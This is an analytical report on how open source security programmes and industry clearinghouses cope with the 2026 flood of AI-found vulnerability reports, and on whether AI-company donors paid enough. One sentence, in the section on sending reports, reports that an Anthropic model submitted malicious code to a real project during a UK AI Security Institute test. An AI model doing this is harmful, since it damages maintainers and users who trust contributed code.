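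By September they were receiving many reports and proposed code changes. Many described weaknesses that did not meet PHP's definition of a vulnerability but were still worth fixing. Reviewing them took a lot of time, so the PHP Foundation used part of the grant to hire a second person, Daniel Scherzer, for a short period (*Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Scherzer already helped manage PHP's releases and now works only on these outstanding improvements.

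Fixing such weaknesses seems a sensible use of the money, because otherwise the next person to scan PHP will probably report them again. Most of the findings Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were of this kind. A count of vulnerabilities or CVEs would not include these fixes, so a programme that judged its engineers by that count alone would give them little reason to make them.

### Erlang's rise from one CVE to 80

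The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation supports Erlang and Elixir, two related programming languages used for systems that must run without interruption. It describes its rise from one CVE in January to 80 in August as growth of 60% a month, but that rate would have produced only about 27 by August. Reaching 80 takes growth of about 87% a month. The foundation may have calculated its rate over a different period. Either rate is a poor guide to future growth because it starts from a single CVE.

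The rise also began before the grant. At the end of an Elixir conference in April, Peter Ullrich tried using AI to look for flaws, which led to a CVE. He and Jonatan Männchen, the foundation's head of security, then searched the most important Erlang and Elixir software at a pace they could not sustain. Männchen had spent the previous 18 months setting up the foundation's security work, including its own CNA. The grant came later, so it probably did more to keep the search going than to start it.

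By early September, the team had scanned and triaged 100 of the 1,000 most used packages, as well as the core software. Roughly a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third were ordinary bugs and a third were dead ends. Nearly half of the scanned projects had at least one vulnerability. The work had led to more than 200 CVEs, some not yet public.

The CVE count understates the workload because, for every vulnerability, the staff also had to examine about two findings that were not vulnerabilities. If August's 80 CVEs followed the same pattern, the staff had about 240 findings to assess that month, or about 185 per full-time employee.

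If the team scanned its first 100 packages between April and August, it covered about 20 a month, and at that rate the remaining 900 would take nearly four years. New tools could make scanning much faster, but the team will also have to rescan packages as AI models improve.

Varsel, the team's rebuilt system for managing reports, lets more people take part in a case without revealing the flaw to everyone. Since August 18, users have been able to report a vulnerability directly through the Hex registry. The foundation now wants maintainers to manage more of the disclosure process. That would remove a bottleneck at the foundation but could move work back to volunteers.

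In Nine Nines' *Security strategy in the age of AI*, the developer of Cowboy, an Erlang web server, describes a drawback of the foundation's speed. He uploaded some fixes so that automated tests could run on them, without mentioning that they concerned security. The foundation published the CVEs immediately because attackers can use AI to scan recent code changes for fixes, much the same danger that Madhavapeddy described. The developer had not expected this and was unhappy about it. The CVE total does not distinguish cases like this from those in which the maintainer and the CNA had agreed on a date.

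### The programme's own totals

Alpha-Omega gives four activity figures for the whole residence programme, which has 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems. The last column of the table shows each figure as a monthly average per engineer over six months.

| Activity | Six-month projection | Per engineer per month |
|---|---|---|
| Project engagements | About 2,500 | 16 |
| Findings validated, triaged or remediated | About 7,300 | 47 |
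| Support requests from maintainers | About 380 | 2.4 |
| Guides, advisories and reusable workflows | About 570 | 3.7 |

An average of 47 findings a month per engineer is about two per working day, which is believable for someone who has good tools and sends difficult patches to other people. The estimate for Erlang was about four times as high per full-time employee. The average would be higher if it were calculated per full-time post, since the 26 engineers include part-time staff at Drupal and FreeBSD.

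But Alpha-Omega describes these figures as projections, "not audited totals". It asked the engineers what they had done in two-week periods and extrapolated the answers to six months. Six months contain 13 two-week periods, so 7,300 findings is an average of about 560 per period. If the two-week count was 100 findings higher than usual, the projection would be 1,300 too high.

Activity is likely to vary from one period to the next. Drupal published 28 advisories in June and 106 in October. An engineer may triage hundreds of findings after a large scan, then spend weeks helping maintainers fix a few of them. Surveys in enough different periods would average out these differences, but Alpha-Omega does not state how many surveys it used or how many engineers answered.

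A bigger problem is that the total combines findings that were "validated, triaged or remediated". An engineer who triages a false report by rejecting it in two minutes adds as much to the total as one who spends a week repairing a critical flaw. An engineer might also report the same finding in two surveys, first after confirming it and again after fixing it.

The number of real vulnerabilities among the 7,300 could therefore vary widely. If a third were vulnerabilities, as in Erlang's scans, there would be about 2,400. If only 5% were, roughly the share of outside reports that Lodash's maintainers accept, there would be 365.

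The engineers expect about 19 findings for every support request from a maintainer. One request can cover many reports, so the ratio exaggerates the difference, but it still suggests that much of their work starts with their own scans or with reports sent to them, and less with maintainers asking for help. Dusch's experience in PHP also suggests this.

Alpha-Omega aims to help at least 10,000 critical projects. If each of the 2,500 project engagements involved a different project, the programme would reach a quarter of that number in six months. It probably reaches fewer, because an engineer's return to the same project may count as another engagement. Alpha-Omega has not defined "engagement", so a single email could count as much as a month of work on a patch.

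### What a better measure would be

Judging what an engineer has achieved requires knowing how many reports arrived and how many are still waiting, as well as how many were resolved. Suppose an ecosystem received 40 reports a month before its engineer arrived and resolved 30 of them. Six months later, it receives 100 a month and resolves 60. The number resolved each month has doubled, but the backlog, which used to grow by ten reports a month, now grows by 40. Without the engineer, it might have grown by 70.

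Each team could record three dates for every report: when it arrived, when somebody decided whether it was valid, and when users could install a fix. The team could use these dates to publish its backlog each month and the typical wait, without revealing undisclosed flaws. The third date should be when the fix was officially released, not when the patch was accepted. Teams should also list reports from outsiders separately from the findings of their own scans. Otherwise an engineer could improve the figures by scanning more code.

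Dates would not measure the burden on volunteers, since a maintainer who answers every report within a day may be working late at night to do it. Alpha-Omega already surveys its engineers from time to time, and it could ask a sample of maintainers how many unpaid hours they spent on security reports in the past two weeks. Their answers would be estimates, but they would be a more direct measure of whether the grant is serving its purpose than the number of findings is.

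Alpha-Omega would also need a comparison group. Most teams started work in the middle of the surge, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the engineers with that of better AI models. The order in which packages receive help provides such a group. Ruby Central ranks its gems by priority and has not yet reached many of them. Gems just above and just below the point it has reached should be fairly similar, apart from the help. If maintainers of the gems that received help fix valid reports sooner, or spend fewer hours on them, the engineers are probably the reason.

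## Other programmes launched since the grant

A comparison like this would also have to allow for help from elsewhere. Between late May and July 2026, companies and the US government announced at least seven other programmes to deal with the effects of AI on software security. Several are clearinghouses, which collect findings from many organisations, remove duplicates and pass on the rest. Unlike the engineers Alpha-Omega funds, clearinghouses mostly work between the companies that find flaws and the projects that have to fix them.

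### Akrites

The programme most closely tied to the grant is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on June 25. Alpha-Omega is providing seed funding, so some of the March money may have gone into Akrites, but the Linux Foundation did not state the amount. All five companies behind the March grant are founding members, as are Cisco, Citi, JPMorganChase and NVIDIA, among others. The Rust Foundation is the only founding member that represents an open source community.

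In the open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' members admit that when dozens of companies scan the same library and each file a report, they overwhelm its maintainers. They also argue that each additional party that knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. Akrites is meant to replace these separate reports with one shared security incident response team and one disclosure process.

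Suppose five member companies discover that Foldaway doesn't check file names. Each reports the flaw to Akrites rather than to Foldaway's two volunteers. The response team recognises that all five reports describe the same flaw, confirms it and prepares a patch. The volunteers receive one report with a proposed fix, and everyone keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date.

Francis Perron (2026), who directs the team, described this approach in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list. By default, Akrites will have a patch ready before it discloses a flaw, though Perron expects exceptions for projects that work differently. He also wants to involve maintainers early in developing fixes. These two aims could conflict. If an outside team consulted Foldaway's volunteers only at the end, it might learn that popular programs rely on the behaviour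 its patch would remove, and have to start again.

Another participant worried that Akrites would duplicate the private mailing list for Linux distributions. Someone replied that the two work at different stages, and Perron agreed. The mailing list gives distributions early access to fixes a project has already made, while Akrites also handles the earlier work of checking reports and writing patches.

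### Who may join, and what members owe

*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each Akrites member must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership tier (Associate, General or Premier). With about 20 members, Akrites could have 20 to 200 engineers, compared with 26 in Alpha-Omega's residence programme. It is unclear how many will work full time or for how long.

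*Patching the Commons*, an unsigned online comparison based on the programmes' own claims, describes Associate as an unpaid tier for open source projects, which join at the governing board's discretion and have no part in governing Akrites. This conflicts with Poireault's account, in which every member pays. The comparison also describes the founding members as largely Linux Foundation bodies, although nearly all are companies, so its details may be unreliable.

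According to the comparison, only members who have signed a confidentiality agreement can submit findings to Akrites. If that is right, Akrites will do little about reports from strangers. Most of curl's reports come from first-time senders, few of whom are likely to work for a member company. Akrites could stop five large companies from reporting the same flaw to curl, but dozens of individuals could still report it.

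### What Akrites has done so far

OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports. He estimated that 30% were duplicates.

The team had by then produced a first draft of its tools. The tools are based on VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for managing vulnerability reports, with language models added to find duplicates and create patches. Experts from member companies were to test the system's security before the team tried it on a mix of real and invented reports. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September, and Akrites plans to release the finished software as open source.

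Going by Robinson's figures, removing duplicates would probably solve only part of the problem, since they would make up 300 of every 1,000 reports. At his earlier estimate of two to eight hours per report, removing them would save maintainers less than 600 to 2,400 hours, because a maintainer can often recognise a duplicate quickly. The other 700 reports would still take 1,400 to 5,600 hours, so Akrites can help more by checking those reports and preparing good patches.

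Robinson's August interview seems to be the latest detailed public account of Akrites' progress, so it is unclear whether the system opened in September as planned or how many fixes it has produced. The Linux Foundation has also been recruiting paid staff for Akrites. Its listing *Senior Site Reliability Engineer (SRE), Akrites* advertises a salary of $170,000 to $190,000 for maintaining the system that processes reports.

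The members promised to judge Akrites by how many patches users install, not by how many it publishes. This standard is hard to apply because open source projects usually can't see who runs their software. Akrites could ask its own members how quickly they install each fix, but large companies with security teams are probably faster than most users.

### Whether secrecy still works

Akrites' argument about leaks also applies to Akrites itself. If each person who knows about a flaw has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten people and about 18% with 200. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of people who know, so Akrites should tell only a few engineers about each flaw. *Patching the Commons* describes a rule that bars people who learn of a flaw from passing it on before the disclosure date.

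Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that so much secrecy is still useful. In a social media post, he argued that flaws are not secret when language models can find them, and that treating them as secret might only delay fixes. Linus Torvalds had made much the same argument about the kernel's private list. Someone replied to Corbet that this applies mainly to easy flaws, and that finding the rest will take more than access to a leading model.

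Robinson's estimate of duplicates gives that reply some support. If 1,000 reports include 300 duplicates, they describe 700 different flaws. At most 300 of those flaws were reported more than once, since each would need at least one duplicate. At least 400, or 57%, therefore reached Akrites only once. Attackers may have found some of those too, and Robinson's percentage is only an estimate. Still, it suggests that many flaws found with AI are not yet widely known, and that an embargo could protect users from them.

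### Whether large companies have too much influence

In the Slashdot post *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites To Coordinate AI-Driven Open Source Security*, BrianFagioli asked whether Akrites might give large corporations too much influence over open source. The main worry is its promise to act as "maintainer of last resort" by publishing fixes for an important package when nobody else will.

Eli Schwartz put this objection more strongly on the oss-security list. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes his message, in which he accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and other Linux Foundation backers of putting users at risk. He had heard that Akrites members could pay their dues in AI computing credits, and that Akrites would publish its own version of a program if its maintainers did not fix a flaw "fast enough".

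In the same discussion, David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, corrected the rumour that Akrites would override slow maintainers. He said Akrites had promised to step in only where a critical package has no active maintainer, and that it will otherwise send fixes to the project on the maintainers' terms. He did not say who decides that a maintainer is inactive.

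That decision could be difficult. curl's maintainers refused to handle vulnerability reports for all of July, but nobody would have called curl abandoned. If Foldaway's two volunteers took the same month off without announcing it, an outside team might wrongly conclude that they had abandoned the project. *Patching the Commons* describes the limits of this power as unstated. Akrites could answer much of the objection by publishing how many times it will try to contact a maintainer, how long it will wait and how a returning maintainer can take back control.

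Companies could also influence Akrites by deciding which software gets attention first. They supply most of the engineers and money, so they have reason to favour the programs they use. Many other people use those programs too, but a library that matters mainly to charities or small businesses might have to wait.

Akrites may also face a conflict over who gets fixes early. *Patching the Commons* classes it as giving everyone equal access on the disclosure date. But the Linux Foundation promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target their systems. Akrites may have to warn some of those operators before that date, and several of its members are banks and telecoms companies.

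### Athena and Lightwell protect customers first

Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open source software, announced a similar coalition, Athena, nine days before Akrites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* lists the bank BNY, Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and JPMorganChase among Athena's founding members. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they were using AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

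Members send their findings to Athena, which removes duplicates and passes the rest to maintainers in batches. Athena also rebuilds affected projects as "hardened" versions before it discloses the flaws, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems* describes how Athena also tries to block attacks with protections in networks and cloud platforms, which could work even if the user doesn't know about the flaw.

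According to *Patching the Commons*, members can get the repaired versions early through Chainguard's commercial product, while everyone else has only the network and platform protections until disclosure. A member bank might therefore have a safe copy of Foldaway while thousands of other websites still run the unsafe one. If the safe copy leaked, it could reveal the flaw to attackers, as Anil Madhavapeddy's public fix seems to have done.

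Chainguard reported in June that Athena's participants had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Findings that didn't lead to their own patch were not necessarily false, since several may describe the same flaw. The company's figures don't show how many patches the projects accepted.

On May 28, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, a subscription service that lets companies report flaws and receive tested patches for the software they already use. Red Hat told Poireault that Lightwell is meant to meet the needs of its business customers. *Patching the Commons* says the service first repairs the particular version a customer uses, then sends the fix to the original project.

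ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer to open source* reports that the companies are backing Lightwell with $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. The money is 400 times the March grant, but most of it may never reach maintainers. It works out to about $250,000 per engineer, roughly what a year of salary and benefits might cost at the pay in the Akrites advertisement. The $5 billion could therefore be mostly wages, some of them for people IBM and Red Hat already employed. Both figures come from companies promoting a product, and neither measures what it has fixed.

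### OSERA repairs the versions that banks still run

The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) deals with flaws in old software versions. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA, a Global Financial Services-Led Alliance* (2026) describes how banks often depend on the same old versions of the same components. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's body for financial companies, plans to let these companies pay for each repair once and share it.

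Five banks, including Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, took part in a pilot before the June announcement. The software company Moderne adapted fixes for old versions of four widely used Java frameworks, and FINOS put the results in a repository for members. Three banks then tested whether they could bring the repaired versions into their own systems. Each repair is meant to get 12 or 24 months of support. FINOS did not announce a budget, but members are supposed to pay for the components they depend on.

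OSERA mostly handles flaws that are already public, so it has fewer secrets to protect than Akrites or Athena. In Java projects, it could save maintainers some of the kind of backporting that has strained Drupal's volunteers. The benefit may be small for software that banks don't use. When a project can't take the changes, OSERA will have to maintain its own public copy.

### Programmes by OpenAI, NVIDIA and the US government

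OpenAI's Patch the Planet is more like the March grant. It started on June 22 with Trail of Bits, the security company that worked on Homebrew. According to *Patching the Commons*, projects can apply for free help, and the engineers write and test fixes in each project's code. In the first week, the partners reported 51 significant flaws and 19 fixes across more than 30 projects. One week is too short to judge the programme, but at least the partners counted fixes separately from findings.

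NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists security tools that members contribute, mostly for AI agents. HPE, for example, is working on a way to verify an agent's identity before the agent can use a company's systems, and Hugging Face has contributed a file format that prevents an AI model's files from running hidden code. These tools may prevent future problems, but the alliance is not a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and does little to help maintainers with the reports they already have.

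The US government launched Gold Eagle the same month. Poireault writes that it will create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open source software and in the systems of American critical infrastructure companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part. The White House wants to use the government's existing powers and resources, which suggests Gold Eagle may not have much new money.

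It is unclear which of these agencies would learn of flaws before a fix is ready. This matters especially for the Department of Defense, which also conducts cyberattacks and could use an unfixed flaw. Maintainers outside the United States may be reluctant to share unfixed flaws without clear limits on how the US government can use them.

Alpha-Omega's blog also listed something called the "Anthropic Cyber Mission" in autumn 2026. Its purpose and funding are unclear.

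### People inside projects, or reports between companies

Patch the Planet is the only one of these programmes that, like the grant, sends people to work directly on a project's code. The table compares what each programme mainly does and who is likely to learn about a flaw before the public does.

| Programme | Main work | Who learns of an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| March grant | Pays engineers inside ecosystems | The engineers and the maintainers |
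| Patch the Planet | Lends engineers to projects | OpenAI, its partners and the maintainers |
| Akrites | Routes reports and prepares patches | The member that found it, the response team and the maintainers |
| Athena | Routes reports and supplies repaired versions | Coalition members and the maintainers |
| Lightwell | Repairs customers' versions | IBM, Red Hat and possibly subscribers |
| OSERA | Repairs banks' old versions | Mostly irrelevant, as the flaws are already public |
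| Open Secure AI Alliance | Shares security tools | Mostly irrelevant, as it does not collect reports |
| Gold Eagle | Will route reports | Unclear |

Akrites and Athena also produce patches, so the distinction is not absolute. But their engineers usually can't approve a change or release a new version of someone else's project. Alpha-Omega pays some people who can, including members of FreeBSD's security team. Drupal uses its grant to pay reviewers because patches that arrive faster than volunteers can review them only lengthen the queue.

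Clearinghouses are better placed to spot duplicate findings. If five members of Akrites found the same flaw, Akrites would know, whereas an engineer in one ecosystem would have no way to tell. The two kinds of programme could therefore work well together, with Akrites sending one checked report and a funded engineer helping the maintainer review and release the fix.

### The risk of duplicate clearinghouses

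Having several clearinghouses could recreate the problem they are meant to solve. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted that Akrites would sound familiar to anyone who had read about Athena. Even as it announced another effort, FINOS warned that separate efforts could cause fragmentation and make companies dependent on particular suppliers.

Suppose ten companies find the flaw in Foldaway. Without a clearinghouse, the volunteers receive ten reports. If all ten companies belong to one clearinghouse, the volunteers receive one. If the companies are divided among three clearinghouses that don't share information, the volunteers receive three, so even badly coordinated clearinghouses could save maintainers a good deal of work.

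Disagreement over dates would be more serious. If the three clearinghouses planned to keep the flaw secret for 14, 45 and 90 days, the first to publish would end the embargo for everyone, possibly before the other two had a patch ready. The other two might also have written incompatible patches for Foldaway, and the volunteers would have to choose between them while attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw.

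The programmes share many members. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both Athena and Akrites, and IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell and belong to Akrites. A company in two programmes can tell them when they are working on the same flaw, but it could also cause duplicate work by sending the same finding to both.

There are plans to connect some of these programmes. *Patching the Commons* lists Lightwell as a source of findings for Akrites and reports that Athena hopes to hand over its response team to the Linux Foundation. OSERA intends to work with Akrites when it sends fixes back to the original projects. Nobody has yet shown that these connections work. Robinson's 30% covers only duplicates that reached Akrites, so it doesn't measure how often Akrites and another clearinghouse report the same flaw to a maintainer. Maintainers could measure this by recording which clearinghouse sent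 each report.

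## The charge that the donors caused the problem and paid too little

Several of the companies behind these programmes also build or sell the AI tools that people use to find flaws. Critics had made this point about the March grant soon after the Linux Foundation announced it, and some also thought $12.5 million was far too little.

### What the critics said

The Linux news site It's FOSS published *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* two days after the announcement. In the headline, the site described the overload as a problem the companies' "tools helped create". The writer, Sourav Rudra, called the grant a step in the right direction but thought that "deep-pocketed AI giants need to do better".

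*AI Slop vs. Open Source*, from the German technology site heise, makes the same charge more mildly. It points out that all the donors offer AI tools and calls them "not entirely innocent". However, it mainly describes unwanted code contributions, while the grant is meant to help with security reports. The two problems have similar causes, but a donor could solve one without solving the other.

Other critics focused on the amount. The Stack's *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* carried a photograph of an actor playing Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. In The Register's *Open source isn't a tip jar*, Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols wrote that he was "unimpressed". He put the donors' combined market value at about $7.7 trillion and calculated that the equivalent gift from someone earning $100,000 a year would be about 16 cents.

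Some maintainers had complained before the grant existed. Jeff Geerling, who manages more than 300 open source projects, asked in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (February 2026) how many other things AI companies would destroy "before they have to pay their dues". He was equally angry with people who use AI agents to chase quick bounties.

The volunteers behind FFmpeg objected in late 2025 after Google's AI tool Big Sleep found a flaw in their code for playing a video format from a 1995 computer game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, they questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to search volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summarises their demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs".

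### Making the tools

A donor could be responsible for the overload because it made the tools, sent reports itself, or earned money from either. These accusations don't apply equally to every donor.

The charge that the donors caused the problem applies to some extent to all five companies, since each builds AI models or sells access to them. It is hard to say how much of the overload came from their products, because nobody has published a count of which models wrote the reports, and people can also use models from other companies. OpenClaw, the agent that let people automate reports, is an open source project. Geerling notes that OpenAI hired its creator in February, but by then many people were already using it.

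The usual reply is that the person who sends a report is responsible for it. GitHub told maintainers that it wanted to "hold the human submitter accountable" for quality rather than ban AI-assisted research. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub applies the same principle to its own bug bounty. It welcomes AI tools but expects researchers to check the results before submitting them.

curl's experience gives this reply some support, since slop largely disappeared after the project stopped paying for reports, although the models were improving at the same time.

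The reply is also convenient for GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant. A chatbot that writes a confident report about a function that doesn't exist has failed, regardless of who submits the report. The companies have had reason to know about the problem since at least January 2024, when Daniel Stenberg complained publicly about bogus AI-generated reports. They share responsibility for slop with the people who submit it and the bounty schemes that rewarded it, though nobody has the evidence to say how much responsibility each bears.

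### Sending the reports

The case is much clearer for companies that send reports themselves. By November 2, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these but released fixes for only 629, so they had answered at least 3,000 without releasing a fix. They may have rejected some of those and still be working on others.

Google also sends many security reports. In *fuzzer and security issues*, FFmpeg maintainer Michael gave a "continuous stream of security issues" as one reason version 8.0 was late. He counted 17 open vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, and said reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, had started to arrive too. Much of the work therefore came from ordinary fuzzing, and AI added to it.

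The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the donors, had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

FFmpeg's demand resembles the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, under which whoever causes pollution should pay for it. A factory that has to pay to clean up the waste it dumps into a river has a reason to produce less. Applied to security reports, the principle would make senders pay for the time maintainers spend on their reports, which would discourage people from sending reports they haven't checked.

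By a rough estimate, Anthropic would owe between $0.7 million and $2.9 million. At Christopher Robinson's figure of two to eight hours per report, its 5,087 reports would take about 10,000 to 41,000 hours to handle. The estimate uses a rate of $72 an hour, based on Contrast Security's example, which put half an hour of an engineer's time at $36.

Anthropic's probable share of the March grant, $2.5 million, falls within this range, so the company has given about as much as it might cost maintainers to handle its reports. However, the estimate may leave out much of the work of fixing confirmed flaws, which often takes longer than checking a report. The money also went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which don't distribute it according to who received Anthropic's reports, so a maintainer who spent a weekend on ten of those reports may get nothing.

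### Whether valid reports do harm

The comparison with pollution works well for slop, which has no value to the project that receives it, but less well for a report of a real vulnerability. The flaw was there before the sender found it, and users are safer once the project has fixed it. AWS makes this argument in its post about the grant. It calls AI-generated bug reports "invaluable" for security, but admits that they can create problems for maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had blamed AI tools in the announcement, told IT Brew the following week that "real bugs" were now arriving and that the core Linux team could handle the work. By May, Linus Torvalds was less sure that the reports sent to the kernel's private list were manageable.

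The flaw in FFmpeg was real too, so the report was not AI slop in the usual sense. Because an attacker can choose which video format to use, a mistake in code for a forgotten game may still be useful to them. The volunteers' better argument was that Google should write the patch, since Chrome and YouTube use FFmpeg and Google can afford the work.

Even when the reports are valid, the companies are still partly responsible. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writes that Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Flaws become more dangerous when attacks are this cheap. Suppose Foldaway's missing check had gone unnoticed for ten years because nobody skilled enough had bothered to look. The two volunteers wrote the flaw, but AI companies made it more urgent to fix by building tools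 that both attackers and researchers can use, and the volunteers had no say in that.

AWS also argues that the models that find flaws can help fix them. Google has acted on this idea. Its *From finding to fixing* acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers, and describes connecting OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender so that maintainers receive a patch with the report. This answers FFmpeg's complaint fairly directly, though only for flaws that Google finds.

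Patches written by AI still need someone to review them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the view of six authors who wrote in 2026 for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. They expect that AI-written code may improve, but that a trusted person must still decide what enters the official version. The "same models can fix it" reply therefore holds for writing a fix but is much weaker for approving and releasing one.

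### Profiting from the reports

The donors can earn money both from people who use commercial models to search for flaws, whether the results are good or bad, and from companies that use models to check the reports they receive. AWS used part of its post about the grant to promote its own AI products, including a coding tool and security agents.

This gives the donors a commercial reason to present AI as the solution, but it doesn't show that they profit from slop. A chatbot answer pasted into a reporting form probably earns the chatbot's maker very little, and the bad publicity could easily cost more. None of the companies has published what it earns from security research, so outsiders can't test either possibility.

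The donors benefit much more from open source itself. Vaughan-Nichols gives the example of Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, which runs on a "shoestring" according to its operator's chief technology officer. Fewer than 1% of internet addresses account for 82% of the demand, and about 80% of the traffic comes from the infrastructure of the largest cloud providers. Some of that traffic must belong to the cloud companies' customers, but the companies could reduce the load by storing local copies.

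He concludes that payment should be a normal cost of doing business instead of an optional gift. This is a stronger argument for regular funding than the charge about AI, because it would apply even if no one had ever sent an AI-generated report. But it applies to every company that uses open source commercially, and most of them gave nothing to the March grant.

### How small the grant is

Critics and supporters can make $12.5 million look small or large by choosing what to compare it with. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million in bug bounties that year, including $1.6 million for 130 reports at one event in California. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $7.7 million an hour. The table shows these and other comparisons.

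| The $12.5 million equals | What the comparison shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 grants of $250,000, the size of FreeBSD's | It could pay for teams in 11 ecosystems for about 27 months | Some teams may cost more, and Alpha-Omega also pays for audits and other work |
| About $60 for each of 200,000 projects | It can't pay most maintainers for their time | Projects can share tools, and many receive few reports |
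| Under two hours of Anthropic's revenue | The donors could afford much more | Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic probably gave only a fifth of the money |
| 16 cents to someone earning $100,000 | The sum is tiny beside the donors' value | It compares the companies' market value with a person's yearly income |
| Less than three quarters of Google's 2025 bounties | One donor spends more on finding flaws, mostly in its own products | Google gets a direct benefit from those reports |

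Anthropic probably gave about 20 minutes' worth of its revenue, but it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. The older donors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have much less of an excuse, since they are among the most profitable companies in the world.

It is more useful to compare the grant with the cost of the work. Alpha-Omega wants to help 10,000 critical projects. If each received one report a month, as Robinson estimated for a less popular project before the surge, handling the reports would cost between $17 million and $69 million a year, at two to eight hours per report and $72 an hour. Even the lower figure is more than the whole $12.5 million grant, and it doesn't include the cost of writing patches.

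This estimate depends heavily on the hourly rate and on Robinson's impression of the workload, and better tools could reduce the hours. But it suggests the donors can't have expected the grant to pay for all the work. The grant can pay for specialists and shared tools, but it is too small to compensate maintainers across open source.

The grant looks generous compared with what open source organisations usually receive. The ACM paper contrasts the Linux Foundation, which brought in about $292 million in 2024, with the Apache Software Foundation, which depends on volunteers and sponsors and brought in about $2.4 million. The March grant is a little over 4% of the Linux Foundation's figure and more than five times Apache's. Eli Woodward of the security company Team Cymru told IT Brew that funding on this level was a "strong signal" that companies now regard open source security as critical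 infrastructure.

The Linux Foundation's income is less impressive when divided among its projects. IT Brew counts more than 1,300 of them, for an average of about $225,000 each, though some receive far more than others. The ACM paper mainly argues that money in open source is scarce and badly distributed because most users never pay. It cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

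Underfunding weakens security because neglected maintenance leaves flaws in a program and in everything built on it. Fixing an application with hundreds of components may also require updating many of them in the right order, so a single unmaintained component can delay the rest. The authors want projects to put more resources into documentation, packaging, fundraising and working out what their users need. Little of this counts as security work, so a grant for handling vulnerability reports would probably not pay for it.

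The charge that the donors paid too little is fair in that they could afford more and the need is greater than the grant. It is less fair to call the grant too small to be useful, because a few skilled people can make a large difference to a volunteer team. The charge also leaves out other gifts, such as the free model access that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing, though credits for its own product cost Anthropic less than their list price.

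### What the donors do to limit bad reports

Money can help maintainers handle bad reports, but preventing them would be cheaper. Several donors have written rules for the reports their own staff send. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report about a flaw that an automated system found. OpenAI generally does not ask for bounties and sets no fixed date for publishing details. It normally waits for the project's permission, but reserves the right to publish if the maintainers don't respond or don't act.

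Anthropic's rules are more detailed. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a person generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI and includes a possible patch where it can. It also tries to agree with maintainers on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project, and usually accepts their view of how severe a flaw is.

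These are sensible rules, but it is unclear how closely Anthropic follows the one about human review. It sent 63% of its reports without independent review. Some maintainers had asked for this, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed other reports, but the company doesn't publish the number in each group. The 45 findings that curl received in November came from a service the project had chosen to join, so they do not show that Anthropic broke its rules.

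Shorter disclosure deadlines will put more pressure on maintainers. For flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic plans to publish details after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.

Suppose Foldaway's two volunteers take July off in 2027, as curl's team did in 2026, and Anthropic reports a serious flaw on July 1. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic will refer the report to an outside coordinator. Anthropic will aim to publish the flaw on July 31, before the volunteers have seen the report.

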